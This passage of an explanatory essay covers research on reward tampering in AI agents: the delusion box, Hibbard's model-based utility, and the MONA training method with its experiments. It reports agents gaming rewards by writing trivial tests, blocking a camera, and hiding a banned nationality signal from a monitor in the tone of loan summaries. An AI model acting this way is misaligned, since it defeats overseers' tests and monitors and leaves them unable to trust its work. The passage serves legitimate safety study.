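Suppose r is 0.8. When P is 0.5, using the box guarantees only 0.5, while not using it could yield up to 0.9. As the agent explores, it becomes more certain that the box exists. When P reaches 0.9, using the box guarantees 0.9 and not using it yields at most 0.82, so the agent uses the box. The two values are equal when P is about 0.83.

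Ring and Orseau made similar arguments about an agent that tries to reach a goal and judges success by its observations, and about one that tries to predict its next observation. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that the predicting agent uses the box because the box's output is easier to predict than the world. An agent that seeks new knowledge doesn't consistently use the box. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

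A better model of the world would only help the reward-seeking agent find the box sooner. Hibbard proposes changing what the goal refers to. His agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes its utility (the score it tries to maximise) from the state of the world according to that model. He compares this to caring about his dogs when he can't see or hear them. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he wants them to be well, not just to have a pleasant picture of them.

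One of his two examples amounts to watching a lamp and guessing whether it will be on at the next step. The lamp keeps its state for four steps and then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches the lamp is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so its average score is (3 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.875. If it leaves the delusion box on, it can't see the lamp and scores 0.5. The agent can predict this loss, so it keeps the box off. By contrast, an agent whose score depended on what it *observed* could set the box to display its own guess and score 1 every time.

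The agent watches the lamp because it needs the information. Hibbard acknowledges that in a world with no randomness, it could learn the pattern once and would then gain nothing from further observation. He demonstrates the idea with two examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that defining utility over states doesn't always prevent this kind of self-deception, because the state may include the agent's own delusion, and a utility function can then reward the delusion directly. The paper agrees that the incentive disappears when utility depends only on the part of the state unaffected by the delusion. Hibbard replied that his proposal differs in spirit from the functions in the paper.

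It is also hard to point to the right thing inside a learned model. Hibbard's example is the goal of keeping a person called John Smith healthy. The designers have to describe John Smith before the agent has learned anything, and the agent then has to find something in its model that fits the description. It might find nothing or settle on the wrong thing, such as his medical records, which are easier to change than his health. The orbit network predicted the planets' motion well without learning Newton's law, which suggests that a model can make accurate predictions while lacking the concept its designers had in mind.

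Hibbard also proves that, under certain assumptions, his agent won't modify its own utility function. This protects a good goal from later corruption. But an agent with a badly described goal would have the same reason to keep it, so it is more important for people to find the mistake early.

### Leaving the foresight to people

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change how far ahead training rewards an agent for looking. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later, even when nobody understands why it works. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", counts only the reward for the present step and adds the overseer's judgement of whether the action will be useful later:

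ordinary training: reward now + discounted rewards from all later steps

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

The method targets tricks that need several steps, such as tampering with a test before taking it. In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered.

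Suppose an agent gets full marks of 0.1 for writing either thorough or trivial tests, and its code then passes 70% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they bring a total reward of 1.1, compared with 0.8 for thorough tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing either set is 0.1, so the agent gains nothing by making its later task easier.

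The real agents behaved accordingly. After about 500 training steps, an agent with ordinary training was given the problem of sorting a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent sorted the list. Across ten training runs each, MONA earned less of the measured reward than ordinary training but did better on a separate set of good tests. The setting was somewhat artificial, because Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that it would have room to improve.

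In another experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. Each right decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Agents with ordinary training still averaged more than 0.4, and their decisions got much worse when the researchers swapped the nationalities. MONA agents averaged about 0.4, and the swap didn't affect them.

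The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole, but the game ended when the camera saw one go in. An agent that looked far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA and accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended. MONA also worked for retraining an agent that had started out always blocking the camera. When the approval was inaccurate, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task at all, although some settings still gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

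MONA depends on the overseer judging an action before seeing its results. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the summary. The agent learned to write summaries that steered the copy, and nationality again influenced the decisions.

MONA's drawback is that people must be able to see why an action is promising. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that baffled experts during a match and later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. With good enough approval, a MONA agent can still outperform a human expert, but a company whose competitors use ordinary training may not accept the lower performance. Farquhar and colleagues present the method as preparation for systems far more capable than those of 2025. They don't recommend it for the 2025 systems,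 whose failures they considered detectable.

MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. The programming agent could write code that recognises each test and returns a stored answer, and any agent could learn to impress the person who approves its actions. The method doesn't remove a model that the network already has either. An agent that has only immediate goals may not need a model, but a language model can learn to predict and plan from text before this training starts. In the grid of nine squares, an agent that cared only about the present run had no reason to deceive. MONA removes a reason for training to favour long-term schemes, but it doesn't ensure that the trained agent cares only about the present.

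### Plans in words

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning in text that anyone can read, which can make their plans easier to oversee. This helps only as long as the text reflects the reasoning that produces the action. A network can settle on a word before writing anything that reveals it, as Claude has been shown to do when writing rhymes.

The loan summaries show how text can mislead even when every figure in it is correct. In one pair of applications, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio when the application said she was Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when it said she was English. Neither summary mentioned nationality, but the agent had learned to pass it on through the tone and then use it in the decision. In both kinds of training, the monitor's penalties fell below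 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experiment doesn't establish that the monitor taught the agent to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information. They think the model tended to avoid the subject even before training.

Training against a monitor can still make a system harder to oversee, because it favours bad behaviour that the monitor misses. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. Developers can reduce this risk by reading an agent's plans without using those plans to score the agent.

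People can test whether a written plan is faithful by changing a fact that shouldn't matter, given the stated reasons, and seeing whether the decision changes. The researchers caught the loan agent this way because they already suspected that nationality was affecting its decisions. An overseer who didn't know which fact to change could read thousands of reasonable summaries without finding anything wrong.
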